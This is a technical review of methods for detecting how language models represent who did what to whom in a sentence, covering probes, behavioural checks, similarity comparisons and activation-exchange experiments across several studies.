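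A rule that looks only at the first noun fails, because in four of the structures that noun is "milk", which is neither the giver nor the recipient. Denning and colleagues correctly say that no "global" trick can solve the set, but a rule that ignores the milk works for 11 of the 12 structures. The rule picks the second person mentioned as the giver if the sentence contains "by", and the first otherwise. It fails only on "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", where the giver comes second without a "by".

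There are 66 ways to pair two different structures, and 11 of them include the exception. The rule gives the right answer for the other 55, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 55/66, or 83%. A classifier has to score above 83% on this set, not just above 50%, before we can rule out the shortcut. The shortcut matters more for the attention heads, where Denning and colleagues found role information, than for the hidden units, where they found little.

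A stricter set can be quite small. It needs sentences with the agent first and sentences with the agent second, both with and without "by":

| | Agent first | Agent second |
|---|---|---|
| Without "by" | The doctor treated the lawyer. | It was the lawyer that the doctor treated. |
| With "by" | By noon the doctor had treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |

Swapping the two nouns gives four more sentences. Across all eight, each combination of noun order and "by" occurs once with the doctor as agent and once with the doctor as patient, so any rule that uses only those two facts scores 50%. A model can still use the whole phrase "was treated by", or the difference between "who treated" and "that the doctor treated", but these are the cues that English grammar provides. The model or the probe could still have a separate rule for each construction.

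### Splitting the sentences

To test for separate rules, researchers fit a probe on some constructions and test it on others. Denning and colleagues fitted their probe on 10 of the 12 constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Each round used 9,000 sentence pairs for fitting and 200 for testing.

Templates should also be split between the fitting and test sets. If "After lunch, the doctor treated the lawyer" is in the fitting set and the same sentence with "before lunch" is in the test set, high accuracy may show only that the two sentences are nearly identical. Dawlah and colleagues used different templates and entities to fit their interventions and to test them. If the claim is about a general agent role, the test set also needs verbs that aren't in the fitting set, because a probe fitted only on "treat" may detect the "treater" rather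 than agents in general.

A split by entity tests whether a probe works for people it has never seen, and here a large number of sentences can give a false sense of security. With three pairs, researchers can hold out each pair once, so 2,400 sentences still give only three independent tests of transfer. The standard error of the average accuracy shows why:

SE² = σ²_pair / m + σ²_sentence / (m × n)

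Here m is the number of pairs, n is the number of sentences per pair, σ_pair is the standard deviation of true accuracy across pairs, and σ_sentence measures the variation between sentences within a pair. Adding sentences to each pair shrinks only the second term. If σ_pair is 15 percentage points, the standard error with three pairs is at least 8.7 points, however many sentences each pair has. Using twelve pairs lowers this minimum to 4.3 points.

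Even above-chance accuracy on all three pairs is weak evidence. The derivation for the tensor code showed that a probe's accuracy on a new pair can be above or below chance depending on which member is the target. If the two outcomes are equally likely and the pairs are independent, all three pairs will be above chance one time in eight. With five pairs, this falls to one time in 32.

Dawlah and colleagues also ran a version with six pairs on Qwen3.6-27B, adding lawyer and judge, pilot and nurse, and coach and student. They halved the number of families per pair, which kept the total at 600. This is sensible, but "nurse" and "student" now each appear in two pairs. Holding out pilot and nurse still leaves "nurse" in the fitting set, paired with "doctor". Grouping the pairs that share a name leaves four independent groups, only one more than before. The 77 occupations that Zhang and McCoy used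 would make 38 pairs with no name in common, provided that the tokenizer encodes each name as a single token.

The same reasoning applies to error bars. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) tested whether models that accept images and text can match the agent in a picture with the agent in a sentence. Each picture appeared with many sentences, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole pictures, along with everything that depended on them. Dawlah and colleagues resampled sentence families, which is appropriate for conclusions about the three pairs they tested but gives intervals too narrow for conclusions about people in general.

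### Checking the model's answers first

Before examining activations, researchers should confirm that the model can answer questions about the roles. If it can't, they can learn very little from an intervention that leaves its answers unchanged. The check matters less for a probe, which can succeed even when the model answers badly.

The question should use ordinary words, such as "Who treated someone?" Denning and colleagues point out that a model asked to name the "agent" has to understand that term as well as the sentence.

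A model may also give a higher logit to whichever answer is listed first. To correct for this, Abtahi and Maksud asked every question twice, reversing the options the second time, and averaged the difference between the two options' logits. Suppose that being listed first adds 3 to an option's logit, and the sentence adds 1 to the logit of "the person in red". The logit for red minus the logit for the other option is +4 when red is listed first and −2 when it is listed second. The average is +1, which is the sentence's contribution.

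Their results show that the first-noun shortcut is a practical concern. One part of the test used text alone, with sentences such as "Blue is pushed by red". On English passives, three of the smaller models scored 11%, 17% and 36%. Guessing would give 50%, so these models were systematically naming the wrong person, as the first-noun rule predicts. Two others scored 77% and 88%, and the three largest, with 32 to 38 billion parameters, scored 100%. Each model saw at most 24 different sentences, so the lower scores are rough, but their gap from the largest models' scores is too big to be due to chance.

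The form of the question also affected scores. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17% on the English passives but did much better when it had to judge whether a passive matched a picture. A low score on one form of question therefore doesn't prove that a model can't work out the roles, and researchers should use the same form in the check as in the experiment that follows.

There is no standard pass mark. Abtahi and Maksud required 85% on the separate image and text questions before they interpreted a failure to combine the two. The three models that Dawlah and colleagues tested scored 79% (Qwen3.6-27B), 88% (Gemma-3-12B) and 99% (Gemma-3-27B-IT), so Qwen3.6-27B would have failed by that standard. A model can also score well overall while guessing on one construction, so it helps to check each construction separately.

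### Behavioural tests from psycholinguistics

Psycholinguists have their own collections of role-reversed sentences. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, adapted some of these for GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, small models from 2018 and 2019. Both participants come before the verb in these sentences, so researchers can test a model by the probability it gives to the verb, without asking it a question. For example, "served" is a more plausible continuation of "which customer the waitress had" than of "which waitress the customer had". If a model distinguishes the roles, "served" should have lower surprisal in the first case. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word.

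In three experiments, Lee and colleagues found that the models could distinguish verbs that fitted the preceding participants from verbs that didn't, but none of the models reproduced the selective pattern people show when predicting verbs in real time.

This design uses plausibility to test for roles, whereas most role experiments try to remove it. Success on the swapped sentences is evidence against the model representing only concepts, because both versions contain the same words. But the model could still be relying on word order. Both versions have the same grammatical form, so it could learn that "served" tends to follow "customer" and then "waitress" without representing who serves whom.

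Later models do far better on harder sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models and several thousand people. Some items used sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" Plausibility is little help, since a student might like either person. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, answered 98% of these questions correctly, while people answered 32% correctly. The people had a harder task, because each word appeared for only 0.4 seconds and they had five seconds to answer.

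GPT-5 was less reliable on sentences such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime", with the question "Did the chef hire someone?" The chef is the patient of "hired", but the sentence lacks the usual signs of a passive, "was" and "by". GPT-5 scored 65% when set to reason briefly and 29 points higher when set to reason at length. Sentences of this type would be useful to add to a role experiment, because a model that depends on "by" should get them wrong.

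A model that follows the grammar in a simple test may not keep doing so when it has other work to do. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used implausible sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". They first dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80%. They then placed a piece of arithmetic after each word and had the models solve the sums before answering a question about the sentence. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, became more likely to choose the plausible meaning, in which the bartender does the blending.

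These three models did better when the prompt contained the same sums but they could ignore them, so the presence of the sums alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-4o often failed on passives, where deleting the small grammatical words leaves "bartender blend cocktail", which describes a sensible event. The other four models became less accurate on implausible sentences even when they could ignore the sums. An experiment that puts its sentences in long or cluttered prompts should therefore repeat the behavioural check with those prompts.

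## Reading roles from activations

If event roles strongly shaped a model's activations, the activations for an active sentence should be more similar to those for its passive paraphrase than to those for the same sentence with the roles swapped. Denning and colleagues found the reverse in four models. Other researchers, however, have recovered roles from the activations of larger models with almost perfect accuracy. The results differ partly because the teams read the activations in different ways.

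### Comparing whole activations

Denning and colleagues ran their 94 sets of sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have between 110 million and 8 billion parameters. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They first rescaled each number by its mean and standard deviation on a large collection of text, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate the comparison.

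In all four models, the activations for "The lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer". Denning and colleagues estimate that this holds for at least 95% of such sets of sentences in BERT, and for 77% to 91% in Llama 2, the least consistent of the four. The main pattern held across layers.

People ranked the sentences in the opposite order, giving the passive paraphrases higher similarity ratings on average than the swapped sentences. Each of the 117 participants rated four pairs on a scale from 1 to 100. The swapped sentences scored no higher than sentences like "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which change the words, the construction and the roles.

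In this comparison, the models' activations differ more between active and passive sentences than between the two role assignments. Role information may still be present, because cosine similarity depends on everything in the activation. Suppose an activation had just three numbers: 10 for content that all the sentences share, +1 or −1 for the roles, and +3 or −3 for active or passive.

| Sentence | Activation | Cosine similarity to the original |
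|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1, 3) | 1 |
| Roles swapped | (10, −1, 3) | 0.98 |
| Passive paraphrase | (10, 1, −3) | 0.84 |

The second number identifies the roles without error, but the swapped sentence is still closer than the passive one. Noun order can't explain this, because both comparison sentences mention the author first. The extra words in the passive, "was" and "by", are a more likely cause.

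*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by changing only the roles. It compared sentences with formulas that spell out who has which role. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" lists Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. For 2,233 sentences with two names, the researchers swapped the names in each formula, keeping its words and format the same. The sentences were closer on average to the correct formulas than to the altered ones, even after the parts of the formulas were shuffled. BLOOM, arguably the weakest model tested, did little better than chance. In the stronger models, then, roles did affect overall similarity when construction was held constant.

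Denning and colleagues had mixed results when they compared their sentences about giving. These sentences vary in three features: active or passive, with or without "to", and simple or cleft. In the three generating models, pairs that differed in one feature were more similar if they had the same giver and recipient. With two or three differences, this advantage disappeared, and in GPT-2 it reversed. It also reversed in all four models for pairs with no differences, but those pairs were not well matched. In each set, 12 of the 22 opposite-role pairs were exact swaps within a single structure, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". None of the same-role pairs had identical structures, and this mismatch alone could have caused the reversal.

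### Classifying pairs of sentences

A role code might take up only a small part of the activation and so barely affect cosine similarity. To look for such a code, Denning and colleagues used their pairs of sentences about giving to train linear support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two groups by a wide margin. They gave the classifier the difference between the two activations in each pair.

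On constructions held out of training, accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a confidence interval of 59% to 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% across the 66 ways of holding out two constructions, and was at or below chance in nearly 35% of them.

This is weak evidence that roles are absent, because a linear classifier may be unable to use the difference between two activations. Suppose the model has a signed role code s, which is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Then

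s₁ − s₂ = 0 if the roles match, and +2 or −2 if they are opposite.

The sign depends only on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has one threshold, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. If both signs are equally common, it can at best separate +2 or −2 from the other two values, which gives 75% accuracy. A regularised support vector machine wouldn't normally find even that rule, because ignoring the role code gives an equally low training error with smaller weights.

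The problem disappears if the man's sentence always comes first in an opposite-role pair, because the difference is then always +2. Denning and colleagues don't state in the paper how they ordered the pairs, but their accuracies narrow down the possibilities. Call the two held-out constructions A and B. If the sentence with construction A always comes first, the scores for the four test pairs must satisfy

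score(A man, B man) + score(A woman, B woman) = score(A man, B woman) + score(A woman, B man)

where "A man" means construction A with the man as giver. The pairs on the left have matching roles and those on the right have opposite roles. No threshold can put both matching pairs on one side and both opposite pairs on the other, so at most three of the four answers can be right. With a random order, 75% is still the ceiling on average. A test with 99.5% accuracy is therefore practically impossible under either arrangement. At least some pairs must have had an order related to the roles, as would happen if a program listed all the sentences with the man as giver before those with the woman.

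The classifier could therefore express the distinction in at least some of the tests. But even with a consistent order, the poor results could have another explanation. Suppose an unfamiliar construction also shifts the classifier's score, adding 1.5 for A relative to B. With the man's sentences listed first, the matching pairs score 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 0, and the opposite pairs score 3.5 and 0.5 instead of 2. A threshold of 1 then classifies only one of the four pairs correctly, so accuracy can fall to 25% even if the model encodes the roles perfectly. Denning and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason for the 32% result, and this would be a specific form of it.

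The paper also reports similar or weaker results from joining the two activations end to end instead of subtracting them. The same equation limits any linear classifier on the joined vectors, so this is not an independent check. A simpler design would have the classifier predict, from one sentence at a time, whether the man is the giver.

Low accuracy from a linear probe can also understate what a network contains. Zhang and McCoy trained a small recurrent network to reverse sequences of six numbers, which it did with 100% accuracy. The part of the network that writes the answer gets the sequence from a single vector, so that vector must record all six numbers. Yet a linear probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

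Denning and colleagues found clearer role information in BERT's attention. For each sentence, they took ten weights from each attention head, measuring how strongly the two people, the verb and the gift attend to one another. A classifier using the weights from one head in layer 11 reached 79% accuracy. Its accuracy hardly fell as the constructions became more different, from 80% when they differed in none of the three features to 78% when they differed in all three. In most constructions, the verb and the gift both attended more to the giver than to the recipient.

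The average of 79% is again above the 75% ceiling, so the order of the pairs must have helped here too. The shortcut based on noun order and "by" can reach 83% on these sentences, so accuracy alone doesn't rule it out. The consistent attention to the giver is better evidence, but it comes from the best of 144 heads, and we can't tell from the weights whether BERT uses them to work out the roles.

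### Earlier readings from single tokens

Researchers had already found signs of role information at individual tokens. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary English text. They then tested whether the probes could classify the same noun in both roles, using sentences such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef".

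In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes mostly reflected the role each word usually has, so they classified "onion" as an object wherever it appeared. In later layers, they classified both versions with high accuracy. The probes were trained on many different nouns, so they give much broader evidence for a general role code than probes trained on two or three pairs of people. But the roles were grammatical, and the results don't show whether the probes would have identified the agent in a passive sentence.

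Wu and colleagues read event roles from Llama 3 without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an earlier activation to show which words that activation makes most likely. Just before a name, they compared the probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme" (the thing sold or given). The word "agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the name's role. After they subtracted each word's average probability, the correct role ranked highest. They did not see this in Llama 2.

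These activations come before the name, so they can indicate which role is coming next but not who fills it. In "The cake was sold by Eleanor", for example, the activation at "by" can indicate that an agent is coming, but the model has not yet processed "Eleanor". To test whether a model binds roles to fillers, researchers have to read an activation at the name or later.

### Building a role-conditioned probe

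A role-conditioned probe is a classifier on activations that predicts the filler of a given role, or the role of a given filler. It takes one sentence at a time, so it avoids the ordering problem. The main choices are what to predict, which activations to use, how strongly to restrict the probe's weights, and which controls to run.

Researchers can train a probe to answer "Is the doctor the agent?" or "Who is the agent?". Dawlah and colleagues used the first question, with a fixed target in each pair and a chance level of 50%. Zhang and McCoy used the second for subjects and objects, with 77 possible answers and a chance level of 1.3%. For activations read at the end of a sentence, the second question is the better test of a general role code because, as derived earlier, a probe that answers the first question for one pair may fail or give reversed answers on another, even if the model's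 role code is fully general.

Because attention runs only backwards in most models, the read site should come after the words that fix the role. The best layer is harder to predict. Dawlah and colleagues read each model about three-quarters of the way up, for example at layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) probed five existing models for role information and found that the best layer varied from 17% to 92% of the way up. It therefore makes sense to try several layers and choose among them using sentences that are not used in the final test.

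Regularisation limits how freely the probe can fit its training sentences. Dawlah and colleagues used ridge regression, with +1 for agent and −1 for patient:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is an activation, y contains the labels, and w contains the probe's weights (a constant term is omitted). A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Without this penalty, a probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, because an activation in Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 numbers and the test set has only 2,400 sentences. Dawlah and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and repeated some tests with seven values from 0.0001 to 100. They also ran a check in which they chose λ using only the training data, so that the held-out pair did not influence the choice.

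Random control labels can reveal whether a probe is recognising sentences instead of roles. One way to make them is to toss a coin for each sentence family and reverse all its role labels on heads. Half the labels are still "agent", but they no longer match the roles consistently across families. A probe trained on them should score about 50% on new sentences. If it scores well above that, the test sentences are probably too similar to the training sentences. Dawlah and colleagues shuffled labels as a control for their steering experiments but report no such control for the probes.

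Dawlah and colleagues controlled for the number of dimensions, because a probe that reads a small part of the activation has fewer weights than a probe on the full activation, which makes comparing the two unfair. They projected the activation onto 16 random directions to match the size of the verbalizable part they were studying. In Qwen3.6-27B, 16 random directions keep on average only 0.3% of a vector's squared length (16/5,120), but a probe on them still reached 64% accuracy on familiar pairs at the end of the sentence. In the two Gemma models, accuracy was 59%. So if a probe scores 60% on some part of the activation, that part may have no special connection to roles.

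The last control is held-out pair transfer, for which Dawlah and colleagues held out each of their three pairs in turn.

### Accuracy on familiar and new pairs

The results for the residual stream depend heavily on the read site and on whether the pairs are familiar. "Entity token" means the target's own token, such as "doctor".

| What the probe read | Pairs in the test | Accuracy | What the earlier derivations predict |
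|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream, final token | Familiar | 97.5% to 98.9% | High under any code that gives a sentence and its swapped partner clearly different activations |
| Full residual stream, final token | Held out | 28.3% | No fixed value; a tensor code can put it above or below 50% |
| Full residual stream, entity token | Held out | 59.4% to 64.4% | Above 50% with an added tag, or a tensor code whose fillers share a component; at most 75% if nothing before the first noun reveals its role |
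| 16 random directions, entity token | Held out | 57.5% to 71.3% | The same ceiling as for the full residual stream |

The high accuracy on familiar pairs is the least surprising result, since a model that answers role questions correctly must distinguish the sentences somewhere. But it is much higher than the accuracy of Denning and colleagues' classifiers, which mostly stayed below 60%. Dawlah and colleagues used much larger and newer models, and their probe had an easier task. It only had to find the role of one known target, whereas the earlier classifiers had to compare two sentences with constructions absent from their training data. Dawlah and colleagues also don't describe how they divided the familiar pairs into training and test sentences. If close variants of a sentence appeared in both sets, the accuracy may be somewhat inflated.

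The 28.3% accuracy on held-out pairs looks as if the model had learned the roles backwards, and it does not favour either code. The earlier derivation showed that a tensor code can produce this reversal, and a pair code with unrelated vectors could also produce reversals by chance. Dawlah and colleagues don't report the pairs separately, so the average could come from two pairs that reverse almost completely and one that transfers, or from three pairs that all reverse in part.

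The entity-token results are better evidence of a code that generalises, and they probably understate how well it does. In Qwen3.6-27B, a probe on the 16 random directions transferred with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for a probe on the full residual stream. The full stream cannot contain less information, because any weighted sum of the 16 numbers is also a weighted sum of the original 5,120. It is more likely that the larger probe fitted details of its training pairs that did not carry over to new people.

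If so, the lower figure reflects a poorly chosen probe more than a weak role signal, and 71.3% is not far from the 75% ceiling. In Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, though, the random directions scored about three points below the full stream. With only three pairs, all of these differences are imprecise. A probe could also transfer by detecting that "by the" comes just before the noun, even if the model has no code for "agent".

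### Probes computed from filler and role vectors

Zhang and McCoy fitted the tensor equation h = W vec(H) + b to a model's activations, then calculated a probe for each role from the fitted vectors without any further training. Their sentences had the form "the carpenter will see the magician", with five verbs and every combination of 77 occupations. They used 80% of the resulting 29,645 sentences for fitting. For language models, they took the last-layer activation at the full stop.

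A computed probe combines the unbinding steps described earlier. The subject and object probes use the same filler vectors and differ only in the unbinding vector. The weights are

W_probe = F (uᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺

where F contains the filler vectors, u is the unbinding vector, I is an identity matrix, and W⁺ approximately reverses W. Zhang and McCoy found that W⁺ needed careful regularisation, because reversing W exactly would magnify small errors in the fit.

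The computed probes did almost as well as trained ones on Qwen3-8B. They identified the subject with 99.7% accuracy and the object with 98.3%, while trained probes reached 99.9% on both. The gap was larger on ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. There, the computed probes reached 89.6% for subjects and 91.5% for objects, while trained probes reached 99.3% and 96.5%.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that different probes may use the same filler representations. The accuracies don't establish this, because the fitted equation is flexible enough to reproduce a pair code. It gives each of the 82 words a vector of at least 128 numbers and each of the three roles a vector of four, so the word vectors can be linearly independent, as can the role vectors and all the word-role products. W can then map "carpenter as subject" and "carpenter as object" to completely unrelated activations. The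 computed probes would still work, even though the shared filler vector for "carpenter" would correspond to nothing shared in the model. Using fewer numbers per filler would make the fit a stricter test.

Withholding some combinations of noun and role from the fit provides better evidence. Zhang and McCoy refitted the equation after removing every sentence that had any of seven nouns, such as "professor", as its subject or any of seven other nouns as its object. On sentences with at least one of these missing combinations, the refitted equation explained 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with 97% on new sentences with familiar combinations. The drop is small, which favours a systematic code over a pair code.

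However, the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Much of a noun's effect on the activation may be the same in both roles, and a concepts-only code could predict that part. The explained variance would then be high even if the fit got the role-specific part wrong. A more direct test would be whether the computed probe still identifies "professor" as the subject when the fit never included "professor" as a subject. Zhang and McCoy ran this experiment only on sentence-embedding models, so it doesn't show whether the finding holds for the language models. Every sentence also had the same active form, so the experiment can't distinguish being the subject from being the agent or the second word.

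### Labelling roles with a frozen model

Griffiths and Musolesi asked whether models acquire role information from predicting text, before they are trained to label roles. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions about ordinary sentences. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is "the dog". They froze each model's internal layers and trained a linear output to mark where the answer starts and ends.

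An untrained model with the same design was the control, because even random layers pass along some information about the words, and the trainable parts can use it. Griffiths and Musolesi scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model marked. The table gives F1 in percent for each model size, counted in parameters outside the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer).

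| Condition | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers, trainable embeddings | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pre-trained frozen layers, trainable embeddings | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Everything trainable | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Untrained layers, frozen embeddings | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Pre-trained frozen layers, frozen embeddings | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

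The pre-trained models beat the untrained ones by 12 to 19 points in the main comparison. Although the models are described as frozen, Griffiths and Musolesi trained their token embeddings on the task. These embeddings make up about 4 million of the smallest model's 4.4 million parameters. When the researchers froze all the embeddings except the one for the marker between question and sentence, the advantage fell to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and vanished in the two smallest. This stricter control may be too hard for such small models, since only one vector can be adjusted to get them to process the whole prompt correctly.

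Griffiths and Musolesi argue that adapted embeddings alone can't explain the main result, because a word's embedding is the same whether it is the agent or the patient. This argument would be stronger if the sentences were role-swapped pairs. In ordinary sentences, an embedding that marks "dog" as a likely walker can help identify the agent without any information about the word's role in the sentence. The experiment shows that pre-training makes role questions easier to answer, but not whether this is due to a role code or to knowledge of who usually does what.

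The team also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular roles and tested whether removing them hurt performance. In their own models, they set the neurons' weights to zero and then trained the models on the questions. Removing "agent" neurons lowered F1 on agent questions by 2.9 points in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4 points in the largest. These figures come from single training runs. Overall F1 on these questions was only 2% to 8% before any removal, so changes of a few points mean little.

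Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the experiment on existing models, and these results are more reliable because they used five runs per model and random neurons as a control. Removing agent neurons lowered F1 on agent questions by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small and 8.3 in Pythia-70M, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. In the larger GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, removing agent neurons changed the score by less than one point. They conclude that larger models spread role information over more of the network. The smaller effect could also be due to their limit of 20 neurons per layer, which covers a smaller share of a larger layer.

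The neurons may also respond to a property that agents usually have, such as being a person. A neuron that detects people would respond to both the doctor and the lawyer in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and in "The lawyer treated the doctor". A neuron that detects agents should respond only to the doctor in the first sentence and only to the lawyer in the second.

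## Exchanging subject and object activations between sentences

A probe can detect role information that the model never uses. An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses it by replacing an activation from a base prompt with one from a source prompt. If the prompts differ only in who has which role, and the model's answer changes to the one it gives for the source prompt, the later layers must rely on something in that activation that varies with the roles.

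Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, measure success by interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer that a causal model predicts. A causal model here is a short program with named variables that the network might be following. An experiment on roles has six steps:

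1. Write the causal model, with a variable for each role.
2. Choose a base and a source that the model answers correctly without any intervention, as *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) did for its exchanges.
3. Replace a variable in the causal model and write down the answer it now gives.
4. Choose the read site.
5. Run the source and save the activation, then run the base with that activation in place of its own.
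6. Compare the answer with the prediction, and the effect with the effects of control exchanges.

### Predicting the answers

A causal model for the doctor and lawyer sentences needs only three lines:

agent = the filler of the agent role

patient = the filler of the patient role

answer = agent if the question is "Who treated someone?", or patient if it is "Who was treated?"

With "The doctor treated the lawyer" as the base, it makes these predictions:

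| Source | What the exchange replaces | "Who treated someone?" | "Who was treated?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | doctor | lawyer |
| The nurse treated the lawyer. | Agent (filler exchange) | nurse | lawyer |
| The doctor treated the nurse. | Patient (filler exchange) | doctor | nurse |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Agent and patient (role exchange) | lawyer | doctor |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Agent only | lawyer | lawyer |
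| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent and patient (control) | doctor | lawyer |

Researchers need to ask both questions. If they ask only "Who treated someone?", they can't distinguish a complete role exchange from one that copies the lawyer into the agent role and leaves the lawyer as the patient too. The second question also lets them detect edits that merely favour a word. An edit that strongly raises the logit of "nurse" would make the model answer "nurse" to both questions, whereas exchanging the filler of the agent role should leave the patient unchanged.

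Near the end of the prompt, the activation may already contain the word that the model is about to produce. If both prompts ask the same question, exchanging that word would swap the answers "doctor" and "lawyer", just as exchanging the roles would. Asking different questions can distinguish an exchange of answers from an exchange of roles. For example, the base could ask who treated someone after "The doctor treated the lawyer", while the source asks who was treated after "The lawyer treated the doctor". Both answers are "doctor", so copying the answer changes nothing, but exchanging only the roles should produce "lawyer". This test requires exchanging only part of the activation, because a complete copy could include the source's question. The problem doesn't arise at the full stop before the question, because the model hasn't read the question yet.

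### Scoring an exchange

Accuracy counts only whether the answer changes, so it can misrepresent the strength of an exchange. In the doctor and lawyer family from Dawlah and colleagues, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" were +8.75 after "The doctor treated the lawyer" and −2.38 after "The lawyer treated the doctor". The total effect of swapping the roles is the difference, 11.13. Suppose an exchange moves the log-odds half that far:

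| Base | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Predicted answer | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 | +3.2 | lawyer | No |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 | +3.2 | doctor | Yes |

The exchange is equally strong in both directions, but its accuracy is 0% in one and 100% in the other because the model is biased towards "doctor". To change the answer, the exchange would have to produce 79% of the total effect in the first direction but only 21% in the second. Researchers should therefore run each pair in both directions and report the share of the total effect as well as the accuracy. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) express effects as multiples of the total effect and, in their main example, run 50 pairs of prompts in both directions.

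### Where to make the exchange

Suppose the base sentence is "The doctor had just treated the lawyer" and the source is "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". The roles are opposite, but both sentences begin with "The doctor". Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, "doctor" has the same activation in both sentences. Exchanging it replaces a vector with itself, so the answer can't change, however the model represents roles. This exchange is useful only for checking the code. If the answer does change, the program is probably reading or replacing the wrong activation.

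The sentences share their first two words, so the exchange has to come after those. At "treated", the model has processed either "had just" or "was", so it can already predict whether the doctor is the agent or the patient. At "lawyer", it can identify both roles. At the final token of the prompt, after the question, it may have retrieved the answer. Researchers need to try the exchange at the verb, the second noun, the full stop and the final token, because a model could store roles at any of these positions and use them from there.

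The base includes extra words so that both sentences have seven words, with "doctor" second and "lawyer" seventh. An exchange at "lawyer" therefore changes its role but not its filler or its position. If the source were "The lawyer treated the doctor", an exchange at either noun would change the filler too. In the earliest layers, this would amount to editing the text, since copying the first noun's activation would make the model process something like "The lawyer treated the lawyer".

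An exchange at a single token can also fail because the model keeps the same information elsewhere. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Exchanging the activation at either word in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as exchanging the whole layer, because the other word was still available to the model. If no single token has much effect in a role experiment, the next step is to exchange several together.

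The positive control is a full opposite-role patch, which copies the complete activation at a site from a sentence with the roles reversed. If this has no effect, a failed attempt to exchange part of the activation there is not evidence about how the model encodes roles. Copying the activations of every token at one layer is a stronger check on the method. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this reproduces the total effect exactly if the prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. Under those conditions, any other result means the code has an error.

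When patching a full activation changes the answer, it identifies a location that affects the answer, but not which information the model uses there. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this point about an exchange of activations at the second mention of a person's name. The exchange reversed a small model's average preference between two names, but because it replaced the whole activation, the cause could have been the repetition, the identity of the name, or something else.

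Another control helps narrow down the cause by using a source sentence that differs from the base in wording but has the same roles. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used a similar control when exchanging main verbs between sentences. Exchanges between verbs of different grammatical classes moved two pairs of probe readings in the predicted opposite directions in 11 of 13 models, while exchanges within a class had much smaller effects with no consistent direction.

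The other control takes the activation from an unrelated item. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studied prompts that conflict with a word's usual meaning. Copying in matching activations at three positions almost completely restored the model's preference for the correct answer. When one of the three came from another item, average recovery fell below zero in all five models, so the mismatched patch was worse than no patch. In a role experiment, an unrelated source sentence, such as one about a driver and a passenger, would show how much of an effect comes from inserting any activation from another sentence.

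### Replacing the subject in three language models

Zhang and McCoy exchanged the fillers of subjects in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their example uses these prompts:

- Base: "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the"
- Source: "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

The correct next word is "actor" for the base sentence and "linguist" for the source sentence. The experiment measured how far exchanging activations at each layer and token moved the model towards the source's answer. The exchange was effective at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers, as earlier patching studies had found.

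They then tested whether a tensor product code could predict these effects. For each layer, they fitted the tensor equation described earlier. It predicts that the two activations differ only in the filler of the subject role:

h_source − h_base ≈ W vec[(f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject]

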